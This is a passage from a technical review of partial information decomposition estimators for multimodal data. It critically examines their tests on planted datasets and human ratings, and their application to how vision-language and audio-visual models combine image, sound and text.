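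Liang, Ling and colleagues checked the bounds against synergy calculated from the labelled pairs after clustering the inputs. For MUStARD this reference value was 0.44 bits, but the dataset has only 690 clips. With 20 clusters per input, as in CVX, the calculation would produce about 0.46 bits of spurious information, nearly all of it synergy, even if the labels were unrelated to the inputs. The bias would be smaller with fewer clusters or clusters of unequal size. The three highest reference values come from three of the four smallest datasets. Small-sample bias would create this pattern, but differences between the tasks could also explain it. Shuffling MUStARD's labels and repeating the calculation would show how much of the 0.44 bits comes from the sample size.

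## Testing estimates against known answers and human judgment

The true values of the atoms are not known for real datasets. Researchers therefore test the estimators on data whose answers they built in or can calculate, or compare the estimates with human ratings of the same examples.

### Logic gates

Liang and colleagues first tested CVX and BATCH on AND, OR and XOR of two independent fair bits. Both matched the exact BROJA atoms to two decimal places. The values were R = 0.31 and S = 0.5 for AND and OR, and S = 1 for XOR, with all other atoms zero.

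Passing this test mainly shows that the code solves the right optimisation problem. Most of the errors described in the previous section come from clustering, sparse tables and weak classifiers, which this test avoids. Its inputs have only four possible combinations, so CVX doesn't need to cluster them, a modest sample fills every cell of the table, and BATCH's classifiers have only four rows to learn.

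The three gates also cover less than they seem to. OR is AND with every 0 and 1 swapped, and relabelling doesn't change the atoms, so there are really only two tests. Neither involves any unique information. MMI gives the same atoms as BROJA for all three gates, so software that implemented the wrong definition would pass. A better set would have four gates that fail for different reasons:

| Gate | Correct BROJA atoms | What a wrong answer would suggest |
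|---|---|---|
| Both inputs copy the label | R = 1 | A weak one-input classifier, which turns redundancy into unique information |
| X1 copies the label, X2 is noise | U1 = 1 | Spurious synergy, since X2 is irrelevant |
| XOR | S = 1 | A method that relies on covariances, which are all zero here |
| Two-bit copy | U1 = U2 = 1 | The wrong definition, since MMI gives R = S = 1 |

These gates would be a much harder test if the bits were encoded in realistic inputs. For instance, each bit could determine whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, or whether a recording contains a man's or a woman's voice. The correct atoms would stay the same as long as the bits remained recognisable, but the estimator would have to extract the bits from the inputs.

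The two overlapping clouds of points from the section on definitions provide a test of intermediate difficulty. In one version, Liang and colleagues labelled each point by which side of the best dividing line it fell on. A point's position therefore determines its label, so the total should be 1 bit. CVX recovered about 0.94 bits, and they attribute the shortfall to bins that straddle the line. The loss is small, but each input was a single number, with 50 bins and at least a million examples to fill them.

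### Ten planted datasets

For a more realistic test, Liang and colleagues generated three sets of 50 hidden random numbers, z1, z2 and zc, for each example. One fixed transformation mixed z1 with zc to produce the first input, X1, and another mixed z2 with zc to produce the second, X2, so the two inputs shared only zc.

The program passed a selection of the hidden numbers through a nonlinear function f, which randomly dropped a tenth of the values to add noise, and set the label to 1 if the average was above a threshold. A label based only on zc counted as pure redundancy, one based only on z1 or z2 as pure unique information, and one based on z1 and z2 together as pure synergy. Six more datasets used mixtures of zc, z1 and z2, sometimes with only half of a set.

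The table lists R, U1, U2 and S, in that order and in bits.

| Label depends on | Stated truth | CVX | BATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| zc | 0.58, 0, 0, 0 | 0.16, 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.29, 0.02, 0.02, 0 |
| z1 | 0, 0.56, 0, 0 | 0, 0.16, 0, 0.05 | 0, 0.30, 0, 0 |
| z2 | 0, 0, 0.54, 0 | 0, 0, 0.17, 0.05 | 0, 0, 0.30, 0 |
| z1 and z2 | 0, 0, 0, 0.56 | 0.07, 0, 0.01, 0.14 | 0.11, 0.02, 0.02, 0.15 |
| Half of each | 0.13, 0, 0, 0.27 | 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.07 | 0.06, 0.01, 0.01, 0.06 |
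| z1, half of z2, half of zc | 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 | 0.04, 0.06, 0, 0.07 | 0.04, 0.09, 0, 0.06 |
| z1, z2, half of zc | 0.18, 0, 0, 0.36 | 0.07, 0, 0, 0.12 | 0.11, 0.02, 0.02, 0.10 |
| Half of z1, half of z2, zc | 0.22, 0, 0, 0.22 | 0.10, 0, 0.01, 0.07 | 0.11, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 |
| Half of z2, half of zc | 0.21, 0, 0.21, 0 | 0.03, 0, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.07, 0, 0.06, 0 |
| Half of z2, zc | 0.34, 0, 0.17, 0 | 0.10, 0, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.19, 0, 0.06, 0 |

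Both estimators correctly identify the largest atom on the first four datasets, but the amounts they estimate are far too low if the stated truth is correct. BATCH recovers about half of the stated information and CVX little more than a third. On the pure-synergy dataset, BATCH estimates 0.15 bits of synergy, compared with a stated truth of 0.56, and 0.11 bits of redundancy where there should be none. When the label depends on z1, z2 and half of zc, the stated synergy is twice the redundancy, but BATCH estimates slightly more redundancy than synergy.

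In five of the datasets, the label doesn't depend on both z1 and z2, so one input contains everything relevant to the label, provided that the inputs preserve the hidden numbers. Synergy must then be zero under any definition without negative atoms. On all five, BATCH estimates zero synergy and CVX estimates 0.05 bits. When the label depends on half of z2 and half of zc, this spurious synergy is CVX's largest atom.

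Liang and colleagues attribute some of this synergy to random noise in the labels. Noise alone can't produce it, because if a label depends only on z1 and independent noise, X2 still adds no information about the label beyond what X1 provides. Clustering and sparse cells are more likely causes, since both can create spurious synergy.

### How reliable is the planted truth?

The stated answers for the other five datasets are much less reliable, because a label computed from two hidden variables is not necessarily pure synergy. Suppose A and B are independent, normally distributed numbers with mean zero and equal variance, and the label is 1 if A + B is positive. Guessing the label from the sign of A alone is right 75 percent of the time. A therefore carries information about the label by itself (0.28 bits), and so does B.

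Redundancy (R) and the first input's unique information (U1) must sum to 0.28 bits, so synergy (S) can't exceed 0.72 of the 1 bit available, whatever the definition of redundancy. The two inputs have identical relations to the label, so under BROJA neither has unique information, and the correct answer is R = 0.28 and S = 0.72. Adding noise to the label raises redundancy's share of the total, which approaches one half as the noise grows very large.

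The planted labels have a similar form, because the program averages the transformed hidden numbers and applies a threshold. If f treats each number separately, the pure-synergy dataset should have between 28 and 50 percent redundancy under BROJA. CVX estimates 32 percent and BATCH 37 percent, so the redundancy that looked like an error is about what a correct calculation would produce. By the same reasoning, redundancy should be between 35 and 60 percent when the label depends on z1, z2 and half of zc, and BATCH estimates 44 percent.

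This explanation depends on f, which could combine z1 and z2 in a more complicated way than a simple sum. One result seems to support this. A model that averages separate predictions from the two inputs should do well if the label depends on a simple sum, but it reached only 56 percent accuracy on the pure-synergy dataset, while several other models reached 72 to 74 percent. But the same model reached only 61 percent when z1 alone determined the label, so it was probably poorly trained. A cleaner design would make the label depend on whether the average of z1 and the average of z2 have the same sign, which is an XOR relationship and therefore pure synergy under the stated definitions.

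The rule for dividing the stated information among the atoms is also inconsistent. When the label depends on half of each hidden set, the stated synergy is twice the redundancy, which fits counting z1 and z2 separately. By that rule, using all of z1 and z2 with half of zc should make synergy four times redundancy, but the stated ratio is still two to one. When the label depends on z1, half of z2 and half of zc, the stated redundancy is zero, even though both inputs contain zc. CVX and BATCH each estimate 0.04 bits of redundancy in that case.

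The totals have a separate problem. Liang and colleagues obtained them from the accuracy of the best model they had trained, using the formula

I(X1,X2;Y) ≤ H(Y) + log2 (accuracy)

For a balanced label and 75 percent accuracy, the right-hand side of the formula is 0.58 bits. This is an upper limit, but it was used as the actual amount. A label with only two values also has a tighter limit, 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0.5 bits at 75 percent. If 75 percent is the best achievable accuracy, the true value cannot be 0.58 bits. If a better model could exceed 75 percent, neither limit applies, because both require the best achievable accuracy.

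The example of A and B suggests how large the error could be. A alone gives 75 percent accuracy and carries 0.28 bits, and BATCH's totals on the first four datasets are 0.30 to 0.33. BATCH may have measured the total fairly well and fallen short only of an inflated target. The planted datasets are still good evidence that BATCH can tell redundant from unique information, but they can't show how accurately it measures synergy, because nobody has calculated the correct amount.

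### Tests of Flow-PID and PIDReg

Zhao and colleagues tested Flow-PID, which transforms the data to look Gaussian, on the same ten kinds of dataset, using the same stated true values. On the first three, it estimated 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51 bits of the correct atom, much closer to the stated values than BATCH's estimates were. On the pure-synergy dataset, it estimated 0.30 bits of synergy and 0.12 bits of redundancy. They conclude that Flow-PID measures the amounts better. But if the stated totals are too high, a method that comes closer to them may be overestimating.

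The redundancy in that last result is 29 percent of the total, again within the range expected from a thresholded sum. Three different estimators therefore disagree with the stated ground truth in the same direction, which is easier to explain by an error in the ground truth than by the same error in all three estimators.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a test in which the known answer was much better founded. They generated Gaussian data, calculated its atoms from the covariance matrix, and then distorted each variable with an invertible nonlinear function. Because the distortion was invertible, the original answer still applied. They compared Flow-PID with Tilde-PID, the earlier Gaussian method, applied directly to the distorted data. The table gives R, U1, U2 and S for a two-dimensional target.

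| Dimensions of X1 and X2 | Truth | Flow-PID | Tilde-PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.79, 1.46, 0.58, 0.18 | 0.62, 0.91, 0.50, 0.11 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.76, 0.02 |
| 10 and 5 | 2.96, 0.54, 0.26, 0.58 | 2.36, 0.32, 0.19, 0.45 | 0.84, 0, 1.19, 0.16 |
| 30 and 10 | 2.92, 2.18, 0, 0.25 | 2.18, 1.13, 0, 0.17 | 1.09, 0, 0.88, 0.19 |
| 100 and 60 | 5.71, 1.01, 0, 0.57 | 4.34, 0.36, 0, 0.25 | 1.48, 0, 1.97, 0.13 |

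In the last two rows, Tilde-PID assigns all the unique information to X2 when all of it belongs to X1. Flow-PID identifies the largest atom every time but underestimates every non-zero atom. In the last row, it recovers about a third of the unique information and less than half of the synergy. These data also suit Flow-PID unusually well, because an invertible function produced the distortion and an invertible network can in principle undo it, which isn't guaranteed for real images and text.

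Thin-PID, the part of Flow-PID that solves for the atoms, matched their known values to within 10^-12 on undistorted Gaussian data. The errors in the table must therefore come mainly from learning the transformations.

Flow-PID's results on real data give another reason for caution, because some exceed the 1 bit that a yes-or-no label allows. Its atoms for the audio and text of MUStARD add up to 1.88 bits. For the audio and text of UR-FUNNY, a dataset of TED talks labelled as humorous or not, the unique information in the text alone is 1.22 bits. BATCH's totals are often below 0.5 bits on datasets where models exceed 75 percent accuracy. Such totals are at least possible, since as little as 0.19 bits is enough for 75 percent accuracy on a balanced label, but Zhao and colleagues cite them as evidence that Flow-PID's larger totals are an advantage.

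Ma and Yu planted their answers in a formula for a continuous target. They drew independent normal variables r, u1 and u2, used one neural network to turn r and u1 into the first input, and used another to turn r and u2 into the second. The target was

Y = w_r·tanh(r) + w_u1·sin(u1) + w_u2·sin(u2) + w_s·u1·u2 + noise

The test of PIDReg used five settings of the weights. Three gave the unique terms no weight and split it between synergy and redundancy as 0.75 to 0.25, 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.75. The other two gave one unique term a weight of 0.8, and synergy and redundancy 0.1 each. PIDReg's estimated ratio of synergy to redundancy rose with the ratio of their weights, and its estimates of the unique terms were close to zero when those terms had no weight.

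This is a test of ordering, because the weights aren't amounts of information. When w_s and w_r are equal, the product u1·u2 contributes about 2.5 times as much variance to Y as tanh(r), so an accurate estimator shouldn't report equal synergy and redundancy. The product also isn't pure synergy, because a u1 near zero makes the product small, which means u1 alone gives some information about Y.

The rise in PIDReg's synergy estimate is a more serious puzzle, because PIDReg, like Flow-PID, calculates the atoms from covariances, and the product u1·u2 has zero covariance with any function of u1 alone or of u2 alone. Repeating the test with independent noise of the same variance in place of u1·u2 would show whether the estimate responds to the interaction or only to a weaker redundant signal.

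In each of these studies, the researchers who developed the method also designed its test. The comparison between Flow-PID and BATCH also involves overlapping groups, since Paul Pu Liang co-wrote both papers. This is normal for new methods, but developers tend to choose data that suit their assumptions, as the distorted Gaussians suited Flow-PID. Comparing methods on a shared set of planted data with exactly calculated atoms would be fairer.

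### Human ratings

On real data, Liang and colleagues used human judgment as a reference. They showed people both inputs and the correct label, and asked them to rate redundancy, the information unique to each input, and synergy from 0 to 5. For synergy, people rated how far the two inputs together enable a prediction that neither would allow alone. Three people rated each dataset. The main text gives 50 examples per dataset, but the appendix gives 10.

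The human ratings run from 0 to 5 and the estimates are in bits, so Liang and colleagues rescaled the ratings to add up to the same total as the estimated atoms. The comparison can therefore test how the estimator divides the total among the atoms but can't detect an error in the total itself. The table again lists R, U1, U2 and S, with estimates from CVX in the first three rows and BATCH in the rest.

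| Dataset | Task | Estimate | Rescaled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST | Recognise a digit from image and sound | 0.10, 0.97, 0.03, 0.08 | 0.57, 0.61, 0, 0 |
| VQA 2.0 | Answer questions about photographs | 0.79, 0.87, 0, 4.92 | 0, 0, 0, 6.58 |
| CLEVR | Answer questions about computer-generated scenes | 0.55, 0.48, 0, 5.16 | 0, 0, 0, 6.19 |
| MOSEI | Judge sentiment in opinion videos | 0.26, 0.49, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.32, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 |
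| UR-FUNNY | Detect humour | 0.03, 0.04, 0.01, 0.08 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.03, 0.04 |
| MUStARD | Detect sarcasm | 0.14, 0.01, 0.01, 0.30 | 0.13, 0.17, 0.04, 0.16 |

Liang and colleagues report that the largest atom is the same for the raters and BATCH in four of the six datasets: AV-MNIST, VQA, CLEVR and MOSEI. But in their figures for MOSEI, the raters scored redundancy highest, while BATCH's largest estimate is for the information unique to text, so only three datasets match. This weakens the evidence considerably, because an estimator that picked one of the four atoms at random for each dataset would match the raters on at least three datasets about 17 percent of the time, and on at least four about 4 percent of the time.

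VQA and CLEVR are also easy cases for a human rater. A person needs both the question and the picture to answer reliably, so the raters attributed the answers almost entirely to synergy. A decomposition of the label should attribute less to synergy, because some questions have a likely answer whatever the picture shows.

Liang and colleagues kept only the yes-or-no questions from these two datasets, so the atoms can't add up to more than 1 bit. CVX's estimates add up to 6.58 bits for VQA and 6.19 for CLEVR, so either the description of the data or the calculation must be wrong. BATCH's estimates add up to 0.49 and 0.06. Synergy was the largest atom with both estimators, but its share of the total was smaller with BATCH than with CVX, at 33 rather than 75 percent for VQA and 50 rather than 83 percent for CLEVR.

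CVX and BATCH also sometimes disagree on which atom is largest. In one test, which involved locating an object that a simulated robot arm was pushing, BATCH estimated 1.79 bits of unique information in the camera images and 0.75 bits of redundancy. CVX estimated 0.03 and 0.24 bits, respectively. Liang and colleagues trust BATCH here because the images were the best single predictor and because clusters describe long time series poorly. This reasoning is sensible, but it relies on single-input performance, which a researcher could measure without a decomposition.

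The ratings may not be a reliable standard. Liang and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They report 0.72 for redundancy, 0.68 and 0.70 for the two kinds of unique information, and 0.72 for synergy. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a paper devoted to the human ratings, reports only 0.43, 0.47, 0.54 and 0.49. The two papers seem to use the same ratings, because rescaling the averages in the second reproduces the first paper's values for MOSEI and UR-FUNNY. Neither paper explains why the agreement figures differ.

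Agreement within individual datasets was much worse. For the unique information in the first modality and for synergy, alpha was slightly negative on all three video datasets, with values between −0.14 and −0.03. Raters disagreed about whether humour or sentiment was present in the words alone or only in the words and video together. On the question-answering data, one rater consistently credited the image with unique information, presumably because the answer is visible there, while the other two chose synergy.

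The overall figure for synergy probably comes from pooling the datasets, since it can't be an average of their individual figures, which were nearly all at or below chance. Raters who agree that VQA needs both inputs and that opinion videos often don't will produce a high pooled alpha, even if they disagree about every individual video. If so, the ratings may be useful for ranking datasets, but not for checking the atoms of any one video dataset.

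The raters were confident in the four decomposition ratings, with average confidence between 4.38 and 4.51 on the 0-to-5 scale. People who predicted the label from only the second modality reported a confidence of 2.17, but their agreement was 0.73, well above that for any of the decomposition ratings.

That contrast suggests it is better to have people do the prediction task than to ask them to estimate synergy. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* also asked people to predict the label from one modality, from the other, or from both. It then calculated the BROJA atoms, using the two single-modality answers as sources and the answer given with both modalities as the target.

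But the calculation needs far more than 50 examples per dataset. For VQA, where people wrote free-text answers, it produced a total of 6.82 bits. The entropy of 150 answers, three for each example, can't exceed 7.2 bits, so nearly every answer must have been different. In a table that sparse, almost any source appears informative. In a variant, the same person answered after seeing one modality, then revised the answer after seeing the other. For MOSEI, the largest atom was unique text or video information in one version and redundancy in the other.

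### Choosing a model from the estimates

If the atoms describe a dataset correctly, they might help a researcher choose a model for it. Liang and colleagues tested this using the output atoms of the ten model types they had trained on the planted datasets. For each model and dataset, they multiplied each of the model's atoms by that atom's share of the dataset's total, then added the results to get a score. A model scores highly if its output contains a lot of the kind of information that dominates the dataset.

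This score had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy. On the specialised datasets, the correlation was 0.96 for redundancy, 0.86 for unique information and 0.91 for synergy. The estimates are evidently related to how well models learn. But the score isn't a shortcut for choosing a model, because it requires the trained model's predictions, and anyone with those and the labels can measure accuracy directly.

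Liang and colleagues also tried a way to choose models for a new dataset without training every model on it. They estimated the dataset's atoms, found the planted dataset with the most similar proportions, and recommended the three models that had performed best on that planted dataset. The recommended models achieved 95 to 100 percent of the best model's accuracy on six real datasets and a group of five new artificial ones.

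Those percentages need a baseline, because many of the models performed almost equally well. On MIMIC, a dataset of hospital records, all eight models in the published results were 91 or 92 percent accurate, so even the worst choice would have scored about 99 percent. The score also seems to count only the best of the three recommended models. On ENRICO, a dataset of app screens, Liang and colleagues list those models' accuracies as 52, 52 and 51 percent but report a score of exactly 100 percent.

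The next table compares the reported scores with the average result of choosing three of those eight models at random and keeping the best. For the video datasets, this average uses the video and text results on UR-FUNNY and the audio and text results on MOSEI and MUStARD.

| Dataset | Chosen using PID | Three chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| MOSEI | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| UR-FUNNY | 98.6% | 97.9% |
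| ENRICO | 100% | 94.4% |
| MUStARD | 95.2% | 97.4% |

The baseline is approximate because it uses rounded accuracies and leaves out two of the ten model types. Even so, PID makes a substantial difference only on ENRICO, where model accuracy ranged from 30 to 56 percent. On MUStARD, PID does slightly worse than chance.

The MUStARD result also conflicts with the usual advice to use a model designed to capture interactions when synergy is high. On audio and text, the two best of the eight models reached 70 percent. One averaged separate predictions from the two inputs, and the other was trained to give the inputs similar representations, a technique meant for redundancy. The three models designed for synergy reached 59 to 63 percent. The estimated synergy could still be correct, because inputs can be synergistic in the PID sense without interacting in the prediction, as the Gaussian example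 showed, but in that case one can't tell from the size of S which kind of model to build.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the selection procedure with Flow-PID and also got high scores, from 96.7 to 100 percent. On MUStARD, Flow-PID scored 98.2 percent and BATCH scored 95.2, while on UR-FUNNY, Flow-PID scored 96.7 and BATCH scored 98.6. Yet the two methods give very different estimates for these datasets. For the audio and text of MUStARD, BATCH's largest atom is synergy, at 0.37 bits, while Flow-PID's is the unique information in the text, at 0.92 bits. If such different attributions both lead to nearly the best model, success at choosing models is weak evidence that either attribution is right.

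## Attributing the decisions of vision-language and audio-visual models

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input. When it answers a question about a picture correctly, it may have used the picture, the wording of the question or facts already stored in its language model, and its accuracy does not show which of these it used. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, used PID to separate these sources in 26 existing models without retraining them.

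### From answers to atoms

The procedure needs multiple-choice questions and access to the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of its input.

1. Average the image's embeddings into one vector and the text's embeddings into another. These two vectors are the sources.
2. Run the model three times on each question: with both inputs, with noise in place of the text, and with noise in place of the image. The noise has the same mean and spread in each dimension as real embeddings of that modality.
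3. Record the probability that the model gives each answer choice, and rescale these to add up to 1. If the choices scored less than 0.3 in total before rescaling, use an even split instead.
4. Pass the two sources and the three sets of probabilities to BATCH, which trains on three quarters of the dataset and calculates the atoms on the rest.

The calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so this is an output decomposition, which describes a model's answers whether they are right or wrong. BATCH also introduces errors of its own, as its results on planted data showed.

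### Differences between tasks and models

The models had between 0.5 and 90 billion parameters and came from 11 families. Xiu and colleagues tested them on MMBench (general visual reasoning), POPE (yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture), Reefknot (relations between objects) and PMC-VQA (medical images).

Redundancy and vision-unique information were small, so synergy and text-unique information were the main atoms. Synergy had a larger share on MMBench and POPE, which the paper calls synergy-driven. Text-unique information had a larger share on Reefknot and PMC-VQA, which it calls knowledge-driven. Accuracy on those two was typically 20 to 30 percent lower.

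The InternVL and Qwen model families had relatively high synergy, while Gemma3 and Cambrian relied more on the text. On MMBench, for example, synergy was 1.11 bits for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 bits for Gemma3-4B. The families kept roughly the same relative positions on both kinds of task.

The next table gives rank correlations across the 26 models. The last column compares synergy with the accuracy each model lost when Xiu and colleagues removed the image.

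| Benchmark | S and accuracy | Text-unique and accuracy | R − S and accuracy | S and accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | −0.76 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | −0.70 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | −0.35 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | −0.59 | 0.40 |

Models with more synergy were clearly more accurate on the first two benchmarks. On the other two, text-unique information predicted accuracy better than before, but never better than synergy did. R − S predicted accuracy about as well as synergy on three benchmarks and better on PMC-VQA. Since R − S can be calculated without defining redundancy, the link between these quantities and accuracy does not depend on the choice of BROJA.

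The correlation between accuracy and synergy may depend partly on formatting. An answer counted as correct only if the first thing the model generated was the right letter, so a model that replied in sentences could score close to zero. Such a model might also give the letters little probability, in which case step 3 replaces its predictions with even splits and removes its atoms. Not following the format would then lower both accuracy and synergy. Two older models, InstructBLIP and Fuyu, tend to reply in free text. Xiu and colleagues left them out of the comparison between families as outliers but included them in the correlations, which cover all 26 models.

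Comparing model sizes within a family avoids some of this problem. In eight of ten steps up in size, across five families, accuracy and synergy's share of the total moved in the same direction. One exception was Qwen2.5-VL, which gained 1.3 points of accuracy from 3 to 7 billion parameters while its synergy share fell by 6.3 points. The text-unique share fell in six of the ten steps, contrary to the common expectation that larger models rely more on language.

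A second group, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), obtained similar results in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, which analysed 20 models on six benchmarks. They added MMMU, which has college-level questions, and MMStar, whose designers tried to remove questions that a model could answer without the image. They found the same split between tasks and the same differences between model families. On the three benchmarks with high synergy, synergy had a correlation of at least 0.72 with accuracy and at least 0.80 with the accuracy lost without the image. Because they used nearly the same estimator and masking as the earlier study, their results support its findings more than its method.

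### Why the image's contribution appears as synergy

Replacing the text with noise removes both the question and the answer choices, so the model has a picture but no task, and the letters A to D mean nothing. In one of Xiu and colleagues' examples, the question is how a car and a window are related. Given only the photograph, all four models in this example split their probability evenly among the choices.

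If the image alone reveals nothing about the answer, R + U1 is zero, and the equations for the atoms leave

S = I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X2;Y)

where X1 is the image and X2 the text. Synergy is then everything that the image adds to the text, under any definition without negative atoms. The data fit this account well. Fang and colleagues found less than 0.03 bits of vision-unique information in every one of their 120 combinations of model and benchmark.

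High synergy therefore means that once the model had the question, the image changed its answers, not that the model combined several clues. Answering "What colour is the car?" only requires looking at the car, but the car's colour counts as synergy because the question is in the text. Xiu and colleagues call models with high synergy "fusion-centric", which suggests more elaborate processing than the measurement can show.

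This also weakens the image-removal test, which the paper presents as confirming a key prediction. Synergy here measures how much a model's answers change when a real image replaces noise, and the test measures how much its accuracy changes when the image is removed. Because both measurements rely on versions of the same intervention, the procedure nearly guarantees a high correlation between them, though a low one would have been a serious warning.

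In Fang and colleagues' results, Gemma3-27B scored 56.7 percent on MMStar with the images and 55.8 percent without them, although the benchmark is designed to require the images. On POPE, models given only the name of an object that might be in the picture still answered between 73 and 84 percent of questions correctly. Either the text reveals far more about the answers than the benchmarks' designs suggest, or some information about the images reached the text-only runs. If it did, the measured loss of accuracy from removing the images would be too small.

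### Layers and training stages

Xiu and colleagues also asked where synergy arises in the network. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to see what the model would answer at that point. They describe three phases. Early layers show little information of any kind. Text-unique information then builds up through later layers, often alongside a smaller rise in synergy. At the last layer, synergy jumps and text-unique information drops.

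The full pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. InternVL3-2B lacked the final drop, and the logit lens produced no meaningful predictions for two other models. Fang and colleagues found the same phases on two more benchmarks, but again in LLaVA-1.5.

A jump at the last layer is hard to interpret. Training prepares only that layer to feed the output step, so an earlier layer may already contain the combined information in a form that the logit lens cannot decode. The lens's failure on two models shows that this can happen.

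Xiu and colleagues retrained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 to find out when synergy appears during training, saving four checkpoints from each of the two training stages. Synergy and text-unique information both stayed low during the first stage, which trains only the component that converts image features into a form the language model can use. Both rose sharply during the second stage, visual instruction tuning, which also trains the language model, using questions and instructions about images. Synergy rose more in the smaller model, and text-unique information rose more in the larger one.

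The paper concludes that models learn to combine modalities in the second stage. But instruction tuning also teaches a model to reply with a letter when asked for one. If the earlier checkpoints gave the letters little probability, step 3 would have set their atoms to zero however well they used the images. The low text-unique information in the first stage fits this explanation, because the language model had already been trained before that stage. Reporting how often each checkpoint fell below the threshold would help distinguish between the two explanations.

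### Noise, averages and fixed choices

Matching the mean and spread of real embeddings keeps the noise at a realistic scale, but a sequence of independent random vectors still doesn't resemble any image or sentence. Both groups acknowledge that masking is an approximation. Xiu and colleagues say that their atoms hold under this particular probe, not under natural single-input conditions, and Fang and colleagues warn that masking may bias the unique terms.

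BROJA requires the text-only prediction to be the average of the model's answers over all the images that could accompany the text. A model's response to noise need not equal that average, which is a more fundamental problem than the noise being unfamiliar to the model.

Fang and colleagues measure an input's information by comparing the model's prediction from that input alone with its average answer when it has both inputs. Under this measure, a model could look dependent on language only because it responds confidently when noise replaces the image. Suppose a benchmark asks the same yes-or-no question about every image, and the model confidently answers yes to half of them and no to the rest. The text never varies, so it carries no information about the answer. But if the model says yes with 90 percent confidence whenever noise replaces the image, the formula assigns the text 0.531 bits,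 which the decomposition subtracts from synergy.

Some published values suggest that this happens. In the car example, the reported vision-unique information is 0.57 bits for Gemma3-4B and 0.60 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even though an even split over four choices shows no preference. Another case is POPE, the only benchmark with much redundancy, between 0.18 and 0.42 bits in Fang and colleagues' results. Xiu and colleagues suggest that seeing an object and knowing its name can each confirm that it is present, but masking the question leaves the model without the name of the object to look for. A tendency to give the same answer, yes or no, whenever either input is missing would also register as redundancy.

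The POPE results also give reason for caution. For 16 of Fang and colleagues' 20 models, the four atoms add up to more than 1 bit, which is the most a yes-or-no answer can carry. The total reaches 1.38 bits for Gemma3-12B. One possible cause is that inconsistent predictions can make an atom negative, and setting it to zero would inflate the total.

Averaging the embeddings seems a more obvious weakness, because it discards the positions of things in a picture and the order of words in a sentence. Xiu and colleagues tried two alternatives, taking the last vector or the largest value in each dimension. For four models, text-unique information on PMC-VQA was identical to three decimal places with all three methods, and synergy on MMBench changed by at most 0.007 bits. They conclude that the choice has a negligible effect.

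Such close agreement probably means the embeddings hardly affect the result. The information in each input and in the pair comes from the model's answer probabilities. The averaged vectors affect only the search for J, the least total information compatible with the single-input predictions. When the image alone provides no information, J equals the information in the text, whatever the vectors contain. Averaging therefore does little harm here, but the test cannot show that the averages preserve the relevant detail.

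The threshold in step 3 also had little effect. Changing it from 0.3 to 0.2 or 0.4 left synergy on MMBench the same for three models. For the fourth, Cambrian-34B, one of the two changes lowered synergy from 0.630 to 0.606 bits. Fang and colleagues objected to the abrupt switch to an even split because it could alter one of the three predictions and leave the others untouched. In their audio-visual work, they blend low-confidence predictions gradually towards an even split. Their own checks of pooling and threshold also produced nearly constant values. However, those checks list 0.63 bits of text-unique information for LLaVA-OneVision-7B on MMBench, while their main results list 0.85.

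Both methods rely on fixed answer choices, a limitation neither group claims to have solved. BATCH needs a short list of possible answers. Xiu and colleagues deliberately chose multiple-choice questions because sorting free text into clusters would make the atoms depend on the clustering as well as on the model. This is a reasonable defence, but it is still unclear whether the results apply to how people usually use these models. A model may use an X-ray quite differently when writing a report than when picking a diagnosis from four options.

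### Video and sound with the question held fixed

Fang and colleagues' main contribution is a way to avoid removing the question. They study models that accept video, audio and text, and they treat the text as context rather than as a source. Their Sensory PID divides I(Y;V,A|T), the information that video V and audio A provide about the model's answer Y once the text T is known. They keep the question in every run and replace only the video or the audio with noise.

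This changes what the atoms mean. If a model can answer from the video and the question, the information now counts as unique to vision, whereas the vision-language studies would have counted it as synergy between image and text. High synergy in the vision-language results therefore does not conflict with mostly unique information in the audio-visual results.

The data came from MUSIC-AVQA, a collection of questions about videos of musical performances. Fang and colleagues selected 1,800 questions that depend mainly on sound, 1,800 that depend mainly on sight and 1,800 meant to need both, such as whether the violin is playing the higher pitch. The table shows the sound group and the group meant to need both, with atoms in bits.

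| Model | Questions | Vision-unique | Audio-unique | Synergy | Accuracy | Accuracy without audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | Sound | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 51.6% | 25.4% |
| VITA-1.5 7B | Both | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 57.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Sound | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 48.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Both | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Sound | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 55.2% | 42.1% |
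| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Both | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Vision-unique information was by far the largest atom, even on questions meant to need both vision and audio. Fang and colleagues call this a "sensory synergy bottleneck". They also report that vision-unique information appears in earlier layers than audio-unique information or synergy. In one example, synergy in the late layers fell when they kept the same recording but changed the question from whether the violin had the higher pitch to which instrument was playing.

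They also tested whether vision dominates by replacing each question's video or audio with that from a different example. Swapping the video reduced accuracy much more than swapping the audio, even on the questions meant to need both. This is better evidence than the atoms alone because each input is a real recording and the test involves no noise.

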